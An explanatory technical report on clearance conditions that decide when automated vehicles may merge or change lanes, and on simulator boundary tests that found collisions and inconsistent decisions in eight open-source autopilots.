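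In the worked example, this warning zone runs from 56 down to 53 m. A vehicle closing in at 5 m/s crosses it in 0.6 seconds, which is enough time for the switch. A vehicle that cuts in can skip the zone. In eight test drives on public roads, the gap became too short for remote planning 17 times. The gap recovered by itself 7 times, and the car switched after a warning 6 times. In the other 4 cases there was no warning.

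The simulation leaves out the time that real sensors and object detection need, but the researchers allowed for it in the test car. The car's response time was about 0.49 seconds on board and 0.57 seconds with the server, excluding the 0.3 seconds they added to provoke critical situations. These response times require distances of 58 and 61 m, compared with 50 m for the RSS example value of 0.3 seconds.

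The software runs about ten times a second, so it would exceed a limit set at the 99th percentile roughly once every ten seconds. The researchers consider this acceptable because the next cycle, a tenth of a second later, will very probably be on time. That is plausible for random delays inside a computer, but a weak radio link can slow many cycles in a row, so designers of systems that plan remotely should test for this separately.

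### Drivers who exceed the limit

Full-stop conditions use the speed limit as the speed bound V. The Department for Transport's *Vehicle speed compliance statistics for Great Britain* (2025) give the share of drivers for whom this bound was too low in 2024:

| Road and vehicle | Over the limit | More than 10 mph (16 km/h) over |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway, cars | 44% | 7% |
| Motorway, motorcycles | 53% | 15% |
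| Single carriageway with the national limit, cars | 9% | 1% |
| 30 mph road, cars | 43% | 4% |

The counters stood on open stretches away from junctions, hills, sharp bends and speed cameras, so the figures overstate speeding on the network as a whole. But they describe the free-flowing traffic in which an automated vehicle is most likely to find a gap. The share of car drivers who exceed the limit also varies by country, from 1 to 66 percent on motorways and from 24 to 77 percent on urban roads, according to *Speed and Speeding* (2026) by EFA, the European association of driving schools.

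For a driver 20 km/h over the limit, a condition built on the limit falls short by about 50 to 60 m:

| Situation | Distance the condition requires | Distance this driver needs | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane change, limit 120 km/h | 163 m | 222 m | 59 m |
| Four-second merge, limit 50 km/h | 84 m | 133 m | 49 m |
| Four-second merge, limit 80 km/h | 162 m | 225 m | 63 m |

The shortfall is more dangerous on the slower road. In the lane change, a driver at 140 km/h who starts 163 m behind the ego vehicle can easily slow to its speed. The driver has less time to react only if the ego vehicle brakes to a standstill at 3.4 m/s², which leaves 0.8 seconds instead of 2.8. In the merge onto the 50 km/h road, a car at 70 km/h is only 6 m away when the ego vehicle reaches the merging point at 36 km/h. If the ego vehicle then holds its speed, the driver must brake immediately at more than 7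 m/s².

RSS and the UN regulations use the measured speed, which accounts for drivers who are already speeding but can underestimate the distance needed when a slower driver accelerates. Suppose the arriving driver on the 50 km/h road is doing 40 km/h. The merge condition requires 63 m at the measured speed, but 82 m if the driver then accelerates at 2 m/s² up to the limit. Using the speed limit in the condition covers this case.

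A condition that uses the higher of the speed limit and the measured speed covers both cases, and adds waiting time only when someone is speeding. It still misses a driver who accelerates past the limit during the manoeuvre. Adding a fixed 20 km/h to the limit would cover most of these drivers, but in the worked example it lengthens the whole gap required from 255 to 314 m and reduces the share of usable gaps from one in eleven to one in eighteen.

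The software can also set V to 90 km/h if it recognises the arriving vehicle as a truck, because British law requires heavy goods vehicles to have devices that limit their speed to 56 mph (90 km/h). Only 2 percent of articulated trucks exceeded the motorway limit. Then 125 m behind the ego vehicle is enough instead of 163 m, even with the truck's weaker brakes.

### The imaginary vehicle at the edge of sight

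Sensors can't measure the speed of a vehicle hidden from them. Bozga and Sifakis handle this by placing imaginary vehicles at the limits of the ego vehicle's view. The ego vehicle follows the one on its own route as it would any vehicle ahead, so it can always stop within the distance it can see. With a clear view of 60 m and braking at 3.4 m/s², this limits its speed to 73 km/h.

The other imaginary vehicle is on the joining road, at the farthest point the ego vehicle can see, and drives at the speed limit. If the view along that road reaches a distance s, the merge condition becomes

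V·tt + B(V) ≤ s

The 84 m required for a four-second merge onto a 50 km/h road is therefore also the length of main road that the ego vehicle must see before it may go, even if the road is empty. The distance grows quickly with the speed limit and with the other assumptions:

| Speed limit | View needed for a four-second merge | With a 1.3 s response time | With 1.3 s and a driver 20 km/h over the limit |
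|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 44 m | 54 m | 102 m |
| 50 km/h | 84 m | 102 m | 159 m |
| 80 km/h | 162 m | 190 m | 261 m |
| 100 km/h | 225 m | 261 m | 340 m |

If a hedge cuts the view to 60 m on the 50 km/h road, the ego vehicle can't set off from 20 m away. It has to creep forward until it can reach the merging point in 2.3 seconds, which means setting off from no more than 6.5 m away. Creeping forward shortens the remaining distance and usually improves the view past the hedge. If that isn't enough, the ego vehicle must take another route or get help from outside.

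Shetty and colleagues analysed a junction where creeping doesn't help. The ego vehicle wants to turn left across oncoming traffic, and a queue of cars waiting to turn the other way hides the oncoming lane. An oncoming driver first sees the ego vehicle from 12 m away. Even if that driver reacts in 0.7 seconds and brakes at 4 m/s², they can be sure of avoiding a collision only if they are travelling below about 17 mph (27 km/h), and traffic at such junctions is normally faster.

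They then asked whether the ego vehicle could accept a small risk instead. They set the upper limit at the estimated crash rate per left turn at the San Francisco junction with the most crashes of this kind. With oncoming traffic at 25 mph, the ego vehicle could turn only if fewer than about 75 cars an hour came the other way. To be confident of that from observation alone, it would have to watch the junction for 443 seconds without seeing an oncoming car. A map with traffic counts would remove the need to watch, but the turn would still be too risky on busier roads.

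They propose a roadside sensor that detects the oncoming car and warns its driver. At 30 mph (48 km/h), a driver who takes 2.5 seconds to react needs the warning 56 m before the conflict.

### Measurement errors

Bozga and Sifakis leave perception to a separate module and treat its output as correct. In practice, the software has to subtract the largest likely position error from every measured distance. Breşug represents each vehicle as a rectangle that encloses its body and can be enlarged to include the uncertainty, to the same effect. Old data also acts as a position error, because the other vehicle has moved since the measurement.

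If the sensors read the arriving vehicle's speed 1 m/s too low in the worked example, the RSS distance is 8 m too short and the UN critical distance is 2 or 3 m too short. The full-stop condition is unaffected because it uses the speed limit instead of the measured speed. This is a practical advantage, since a full-stop condition has to account for vehicles more than 150 m away, and sensors measure the speed of distant vehicles less accurately.

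No margin protects against a vehicle that the sensors miss completely. The imaginary vehicle helps only where the software correctly identifies the road as hidden, for example behind a hedge. If the software wrongly classifies a stretch of road as visible and empty, it places the imaginary vehicle too far away. The limit of sight should therefore be the greatest distance at which the sensors reliably detect a small vehicle, such as a motorcycle, in the current weather.

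### Two vehicles entering the same gap

A longer gap doesn't prevent a collision when two vehicles head for the same place in a middle lane from opposite sides. In the worked example, the middle lane would need a 347 m gap to give both vehicles their full stopping distances, and they would still collide if they moved over side by side.

The ego vehicle can't rely on seeing the other car move. If the lanes are 3.5 m wide and the cars 1.8 m, the cars start 5.2 m apart sideways. If both move inwards at 1 m/s, they touch after 2.6 seconds. With the RSS sideways values used earlier, two automated cars must begin to correct after 1.6 seconds. If the other driver is human and takes 1.3 seconds to respond, the sideways distance becomes unsafe after half a second. By then the other car has moved half a metre, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary drifting within a lane.

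The indicator gives an earlier warning, so a vehicle in mixed traffic should watch the indicators on both sides. In the worked example, the ego vehicle should check the lane beyond the middle one from 163 m behind to 92 m ahead, the same stretch it needs free in the middle lane.

Two of the UN regulations require three seconds of indicating, which is longer than the slowest human response considered above. If both vehicles signal at the same time, the random delays that Bochmann and colleagues propose determine which one goes. Neither measure works if a human driver doesn't indicate, and the ego vehicle's last resort is then to steer back.

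### What IEEE 2846 asks developers to declare

Developers often set these numbers in software, where the choice is hard to see. The standard IEEE 2846 (IEEE, 2022), published in April 2022, lists assumptions about other road users that developers must take into account in the safety models of automated vehicles. It covers reasonably foreseeable behaviour, which it defines as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". By that definition, a driver doing 10 mph over the limit on a British motorway is foreseeable, so a developer who uses the limit itself as V would have to explain why.

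The standard lists the quantities that need a bound in each of several common driving situations. According to the IEEE slides, a vehicle following another needs a bound on how hard the one ahead may brake. A vehicle being followed also needs bounds on how fast the follower may accelerate, how weakly it may brake and how late it may respond. Other situations involve vehicles alongside and junctions with hidden road users. The slides show no lane change by the ego vehicle, but describe the situations as building blocks for more complex ones.

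The clearance conditions fill in these bounds very differently:

| Assumption | Full stop (Bozga and Sifakis) | RSS example values | UN Regulation 157 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest braking by the front vehicle | may stop instantly | 8 m/s² | outside the formula |
| Weakest braking by the arriving vehicle | 3.4 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 3 m/s² |
| Acceleration of the arriving vehicle | any, up to the speed limit | 2 m/s² during the response time | none |
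| Response time of the arriving driver | none | 0.3 s, or 1.3 s for a human | 0.4 or 1.4 s |

IEEE 2846 doesn't specify which values are right. *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) notes that the standard leaves refining them to regulators and manufacturers, and doesn't settle how the conditions a vehicle is designed for should change the assumptions. This matters for braking because a car approved for icy roads needs very different values from one that drives only in dry weather. IEEE (2024) has since issued a recommended practice, IEEE 3321, with methods for choosing the values, updating them as a situation develops and checking the results. IEEE has also amended IEEE 2846.

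The standard makes assumptions easier to compare, but it doesn't make them compatible. *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (2026) points out that the standard contains no procedure for assessing conformity and doesn't guarantee that conforming vehicles are safe together. For example, one manufacturer might assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 8 m/s², while another builds a car that brakes at 10 m/s², and both could declare their values openly. If the first manufacturer's car follows the second's at 25 m/s and at exactly its RSS distance, and the car in front brakes at 10 m/s² while the follower brakes at only the 4 m/s² assumed in the formula, the follower hits the car in front at 28 km/h.

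## Tests of autopilots at the boundary of the condition

Even if a developer declares sensible values for braking, response time and speed, the software may still enter the wrong gaps. Testers can check for this in a simulator by using the clearance condition to place the arriving vehicle and the front vehicle where a safe entry only just becomes possible, then observing whether the autopilot waits or goes.

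Tests must be chosen precisely because badly chosen ones can be unfairly hard or too easy to be informative. Li and colleagues (2025) cite an analysis of AV-Fuzzer, a tool that makes the surrounding vehicles drive aggressively. Those vehicles caused 151 of the 192 collisions it produced, so most of the collisions were not evidence of a fault in the autopilot.

Picking starting distances at random can make a test too easy. Suppose the ego vehicle ignores all traffic and drives to the merging point at the same constant speed as the arriving vehicle. If the two collide only when both are within 5 m of the merging point, their starting distances must differ by no more than 10 m for a collision to happen. If the tester picks both distances at random between 0 and 100 m, this vehicle would pass about four tests in five.

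### From the condition to a test case

In their 2024 tests, Li and colleagues fix the ego vehicle's speed and, for merges and crossings, place it exactly its stopping distance from the conflict point. The arriving vehicle starts at the speed limit and the front vehicle is stationary, as their inequalities assume.

For example, Apollo approaches an 80 km/h road at 10 m/s and starts 17.3 m before the merging point. The condition requires the arriving vehicle to be at least 95.1 m from that point and the front vehicle at least 21.8 m beyond it. The testers vary both distances from 0 to 320 m in steps of 40 m, and add more cases wherever the outcome changes from waiting to going. Apollo waited when the arriving vehicle started 100 m away or closer. From 105 m, it merged safely as long as the front vehicle was at least 5 m past the merging point. It switched from waiting to merging within 10 m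 of the calculated distance.

Because the ego vehicle can still stop when the test begins, waiting is safe at any distance. If it merges into a gap that is too short and causes a collision, it should have waited. The calculated boundary is needed mainly to judge the opposite fault, waiting when there is enough room to go.

### Rationality and determinacy

The method compares cases by difficulty. Case A is easier than case B if every way of driving that is safe in B is also safe in A. A case becomes easier when the arriving vehicle is farther away or slower, or when the front vehicle is farther ahead or faster. The boundary case is the hardest one in which the ego vehicle can still enter safely.

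An autopilot is called rational if passing a hard case implies that it passes every easier one. The name comes from the principle in AI research that an agent takes an action if it knows the action will achieve its goal. For a rational autopilot, a few tests at the boundary cover all the easier situations beyond it. An autopilot is not rational if it collides in a case easier than one it passed, or waits there for no reason.

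An autopilot is determinate if success from one starting state implies that it would also succeed when started from any state the vehicle passes through on the way. Li and colleagues give an example in which the simulator Carla's built-in autopilot is not determinate at a crossing with a yield sign. Starting 11.05 m before the junction at 5 m/s, with the arriving vehicle 27.6 m away, it crosses safely. After the first 2.7 m of that run, it is moving at 6.3 m/s and the arriving vehicle is 20.75 m away. When a new run starts from exactly this state, the autopilot accelerates less and the vehicles collide.

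All eight autopilots in the 2025 study lack determinacy when accelerating, and all except LGSVL lack it when braking. As described earlier for Apollo, an autopilot with the braking fault needs more room to stop from a given speed if it has only just begun to brake. From 27.5 m/s, Apollo needs 26 m more if it starts braking at that speed than if it started at 30 m/s, and Autoware needs 22 m more.

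A tester who has seen such a vehicle stop safely from 30 m/s must therefore still test it from 27.5 m/s. Indeterminate acceleration also affects the vehicle's own clearance check. If the software predicts the time to the merging point from the current speed alone, the prediction can be wrong partway through the manoeuvre.

### The 2024 tests of four autopilots

Li and colleagues tested Apollo, Autoware and the built-in autopilots of the simulators Carla and LGSVL in 14,506 cases and found defects in 3,962 of them, or 27 percent.

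| Scenario | Cases | Cases with defects | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge at a yield sign | 4,687 | 781 (17%) | 781 |
| Lane change | 5,967 | 1,282 (21%) | 403 |
| Crossing with a yield sign | 3,622 | 1,819 (50%) | 221 |
| Crossing with traffic lights | 230 | 80 (35%) | 0 |

Most defects at crossings were rule violations without a collision. In many cases the ego vehicle and the arriving vehicle were in the junction at the same time, or the ego vehicle stopped inside it.

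The four autopilots failed in quite different ways when merging and changing lanes:

| Autopilot | Collisions in merges | Collisions in lane changes | Other results in lane changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 8 of 1,002 | 15 of 2,688 | 667 software failures, 212 cases of blocking the arriving vehicle |
| Autoware | 176 of 979 | 0 of 381 | never changed lanes |
| Carla | 102 of 1,137 | 209 of 1,191 | never changed lanes at 15 or 20 m/s |
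| LGSVL | 495 of 1,569 | 179 of 1,707 | none |

In all eight of Apollo's merge collisions, Apollo was stationary and the arriving vehicle 90 m away at the start, although 59.5 m would have been enough to merge safely. Apollo waited, then set off just as the arriving vehicle reached the merging point, and hit its side.

In most of Autoware's collisions, the arriving vehicle hit the ego vehicle. At 10 and 15 m/s, Autoware began to merge but accelerated too little, or stopped at the merging point. Its acceleration limit is only 1 m/s². In some of these cases the gap was long enough, so the decision to merge was correct but the vehicle failed to carry it out. Bozga and Sifakis's proof doesn't cover this failure, because it assumes that the ego vehicle drives as its software predicted.

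In lane changes at 5 m/s, Apollo often started to move over and then found no feasible path, which the testers recorded as a software failure. At 15 m/s, it changed lanes safely only when the arriving vehicle was at least 180 m from the merging point and the front vehicle at least 190 m beyond it, whereas the condition requires 79.5 m and 31.7 m, respectively. At shorter distances, Apollo often stopped between the lanes and blocked the arriving vehicle.

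Autoware stayed in its lane in every test, and the testers found two reasons in its software. While the vehicle is moving, Autoware steers across at such a shallow angle that it would hit a vehicle 54.3 m ahead in its own lane. It also has its own clearance condition for the arriving vehicle, with v_a as that vehicle's speed and v_e as the ego vehicle's:

3·v_a + v_a²/2 − v_e²/2

This is a relative-braking condition with a response time of 3 seconds and a braking rate of 1 m/s² for both vehicles, about what a car can manage on ice. Stopping first would let the ego vehicle steer across at a larger angle, but the formula would then require 313 m on an 80 km/h road. In the worked example, it would require 228 m behind the ego vehicle, compared with 163 m for the full-stop condition. But at 20 m/s in the tests, it requires only 113 m, so in most of those cases the steering angle must have kept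 Autoware in its lane.

### Four autopilots built on neural networks

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* applies the same method, under the name critical configuration testing (CCTest), to InterFuser, MILE, Transfuser and LMDrive. These autopilots use neural networks to turn camera images, and in most cases laser scans, into a planned path or directly into steering and braking commands. LMDrive contains a large language model.

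The four autopilots have top speeds of only 4.0 to 6.5 m/s, so the testers started the ego vehicle at rest or at 4 m/s and usually placed the arriving vehicle no more than 40 m away. They ran each case five times because the simulator could produce different sensor data for the same situation.

Repeated runs showed that InterFuser is unpredictable at the boundary. In five runs of one merge from a standstill, with the arriving vehicle 11.3 m away and the front vehicle 400 m ahead, InterFuser variously merged safely, waited, hit the arriving vehicle, and was hit by it. With the arriving vehicle 25 m away, it merged safely in nearly every run, but one run with the front vehicle 240 m ahead ended in a collision. A single safe run by such a system is therefore weak evidence that it will be safe even in the same case.

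Developers had already compared these four autopilots on the Carla Leaderboard, a public ranking that scores simulated drives. The score is the share of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each incident, such as 0.6 for a collision with another vehicle. Five of the leaderboard's ten types of difficult situation involve abnormal conditions, such as a damaged road, or other road users who break the rules. A collision lowers the score even if the autopilot couldn't have avoided it. According to Li and colleagues, the ego vehicle was not at fault in 25 of 104 collisions recorded on the leaderboard.

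### The eight autopilots compared

The 2025 study by Li and colleagues sorts the failures of all eight autopilots by where they occur. For the four older autopilots, the percentages match the 2024 counts, so the study has evidently reclassified the same runs. These are its results for the four neural-network autopilots:

| Share of test cases | InterFuser | MILE | Transfuser | LMDrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
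| Merge: unsafe at the switch from caution to progress | 5.1% | 9.5% | 6.8% | 2.5% |
| Merge: unsafe in a case easier than one it passed | 1.7% | none | 4.2% | 4.9% |
| Lane change: unsafe at the switch | 12.5% | never changed lanes | never changed lanes | never changed lanes |
| Lane change: unsafe in an easier case | 3.8% | – | – | – |

Failures at the switch from caution to progress were the most frequent kind. They affected up to 71.5 percent of cases, the rate for Transfuser at crossings with a yield sign. Li and colleagues write that all eight autopilots had such failures in at least two of the four scenario types, but their table supports this for only seven. It lists them for LMDrive only in merges, because LMDrive failed in the other three types regardless of the distances.

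Li and colleagues think the switch is difficult because it is rare and requires a precise calculation from several speeds and distances. Such failures are predictable because they cluster around a boundary that testers can compute.

Irrational failures, in which an autopilot passes one case but has an unsafe outcome in an easier one, are harder to find. Five of the eight autopilots, Apollo and the four built on neural networks, had such failures, at rates between 1.7 and 7.3 percent depending on the autopilot and scenario. For these autopilots, passing at the boundary doesn't show that the easier cases are safe, so testers would have to search the whole range of distances.

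Apollo was also needlessly cautious in 12.7 percent of its merge cases, mainly when it approached at 15 m/s. It merged when the arriving vehicle started 65 to 80 m away but waited when that vehicle started 90 to 150 m away.

LMDrive behaved inconsistently in a simpler situation. From a standstill at the entrance to a main road, it merged ahead of an arriving vehicle 35 m from the merging point. When the testers added a second vehicle 45 m from the merging point, LMDrive waited for both to pass. The second vehicle should make no difference, because it is behind the first and would still be behind it after the merge. Waiting was safe, but it undermines a simplification shared by all the clearance conditions, that only the nearest vehicle on each side matters. This is relevant to dense traffic, where there is nearly always a second vehicle.

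Li and colleagues similarly report that autopilots can pass a test and then fail it when the testers rotate the whole situation on the map without changing the vehicles' distances or speeds.

*Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) extends the argument to AI driving agents in general. Many test methods assume that adding irrelevant vehicles or relaxing the distances won't change the result, but simulated tests show that this assumption often fails. The paper attributes this to AI systems relying on patterns from their training and lacking robust common sense. If that is right, better training may make such failures rarer without giving testers a way to rule them out.

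### How far to trust the results

The 27 percent defect rate from 2024 depends on how the testers chose cases, and it is not a crash rate. They added cases wherever an autopilot's behaviour changed, so an autopilot with erratic results got more tests in the region where it failed. They ran Apollo through 2,688 lane-change cases and Autoware, which always waited, through 381. The percentages therefore don't measure how often a vehicle would fail in ordinary traffic, and they are a poor basis for ranking the autopilots.

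A more serious problem is that the order from harder to easier cases assumes the arriving vehicle keeps driving at the speed limit, but in the simulations an autopilot drives it and reacts to the situation. This largely explains Apollo's apparent irrationality at 15 m/s. In both groups of cases, the ego vehicle stopped at the edge of the main road. When the arriving vehicle started 90 to 150 m away, it had time to shift sideways within its lane and pass. When it started closer, it didn't have time to do this, so it stopped and let the ego vehicle go.

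Moving the front vehicle farther away can also make a case harder. In the merge tests from a standstill with the arriving vehicle 90 m away, Apollo merged safely when the front vehicle was 5 to 30 m past the merging point, waited when it was 35 to 85 m past, and collided when it was 90 m or more past. This is probably because a parked vehicle close to the merging point forces the arriving vehicle to brake too. Some of the failures classed as irrational may therefore reflect how two autopilots interact. Testers could separate this interaction from the merging autopilot's own errors by moving the arriving vehicle along a fixed path at constant speed.

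The yardstick also needs care, because it is the researchers' own condition:

- **Merges.** The 2025 study prints the merge condition without the arriving vehicle's stopping distance. In the earlier example with Apollo, this cuts the required distance from 100 to 40 m. An arriving vehicle at 80 km/h would then reach the merging point at the same moment as the ego vehicle. The counts for the four older autopilots don't depend on this, since they come from tests that used the full condition, but an engineer should not copy the shorter one.
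- **Lane changes.** The CCTest cases start the ego vehicle only 1.9 m behind a parked vehicle, which raises the problem of steering room described earlier. InterFuser often managed the lane change in simulation, but staying in the lane is not clearly a fault.

The simulations left out many of the difficulties of real traffic. The four older autopilots received exact positions and speeds from the simulator, so the tests did not cover errors in perception. The arriving vehicle kept to the speed limit, which many real drivers exceed. For the 2024 tests, the researchers also changed settings to make runs repeatable. For example, they made Autoware run its modules in a strict order and switched off Apollo's parallel processing. These tests therefore covered only one of the ways each autopilot can behave.

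These omissions make a pass less convincing, but most of them make a failure stronger evidence of a fault in the autopilot, because the vehicle knows every position exactly, the other driver obeys the law, and the vehicle can still stop safely.

The results do not apply directly to commercial fleets. All eight systems are open research software, and the neural-network autopilots never exceeded 23 km/h. Li and colleagues acknowledge that companies probably build their autopilots with much greater care, but say that their findings agree with experience on real roads. They report no tests of a commercial system, however. The motorway tests near Nashville measured the gaps that production cars accepted, but did not systematically test the cars at the boundary.

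The 2024 simulator, maps and configured autopilots are public, so a manufacturer could run the same cases on its own software. The manufacturer would first have to measure its vehicle's braking and acceleration, because the boundary depends on both.
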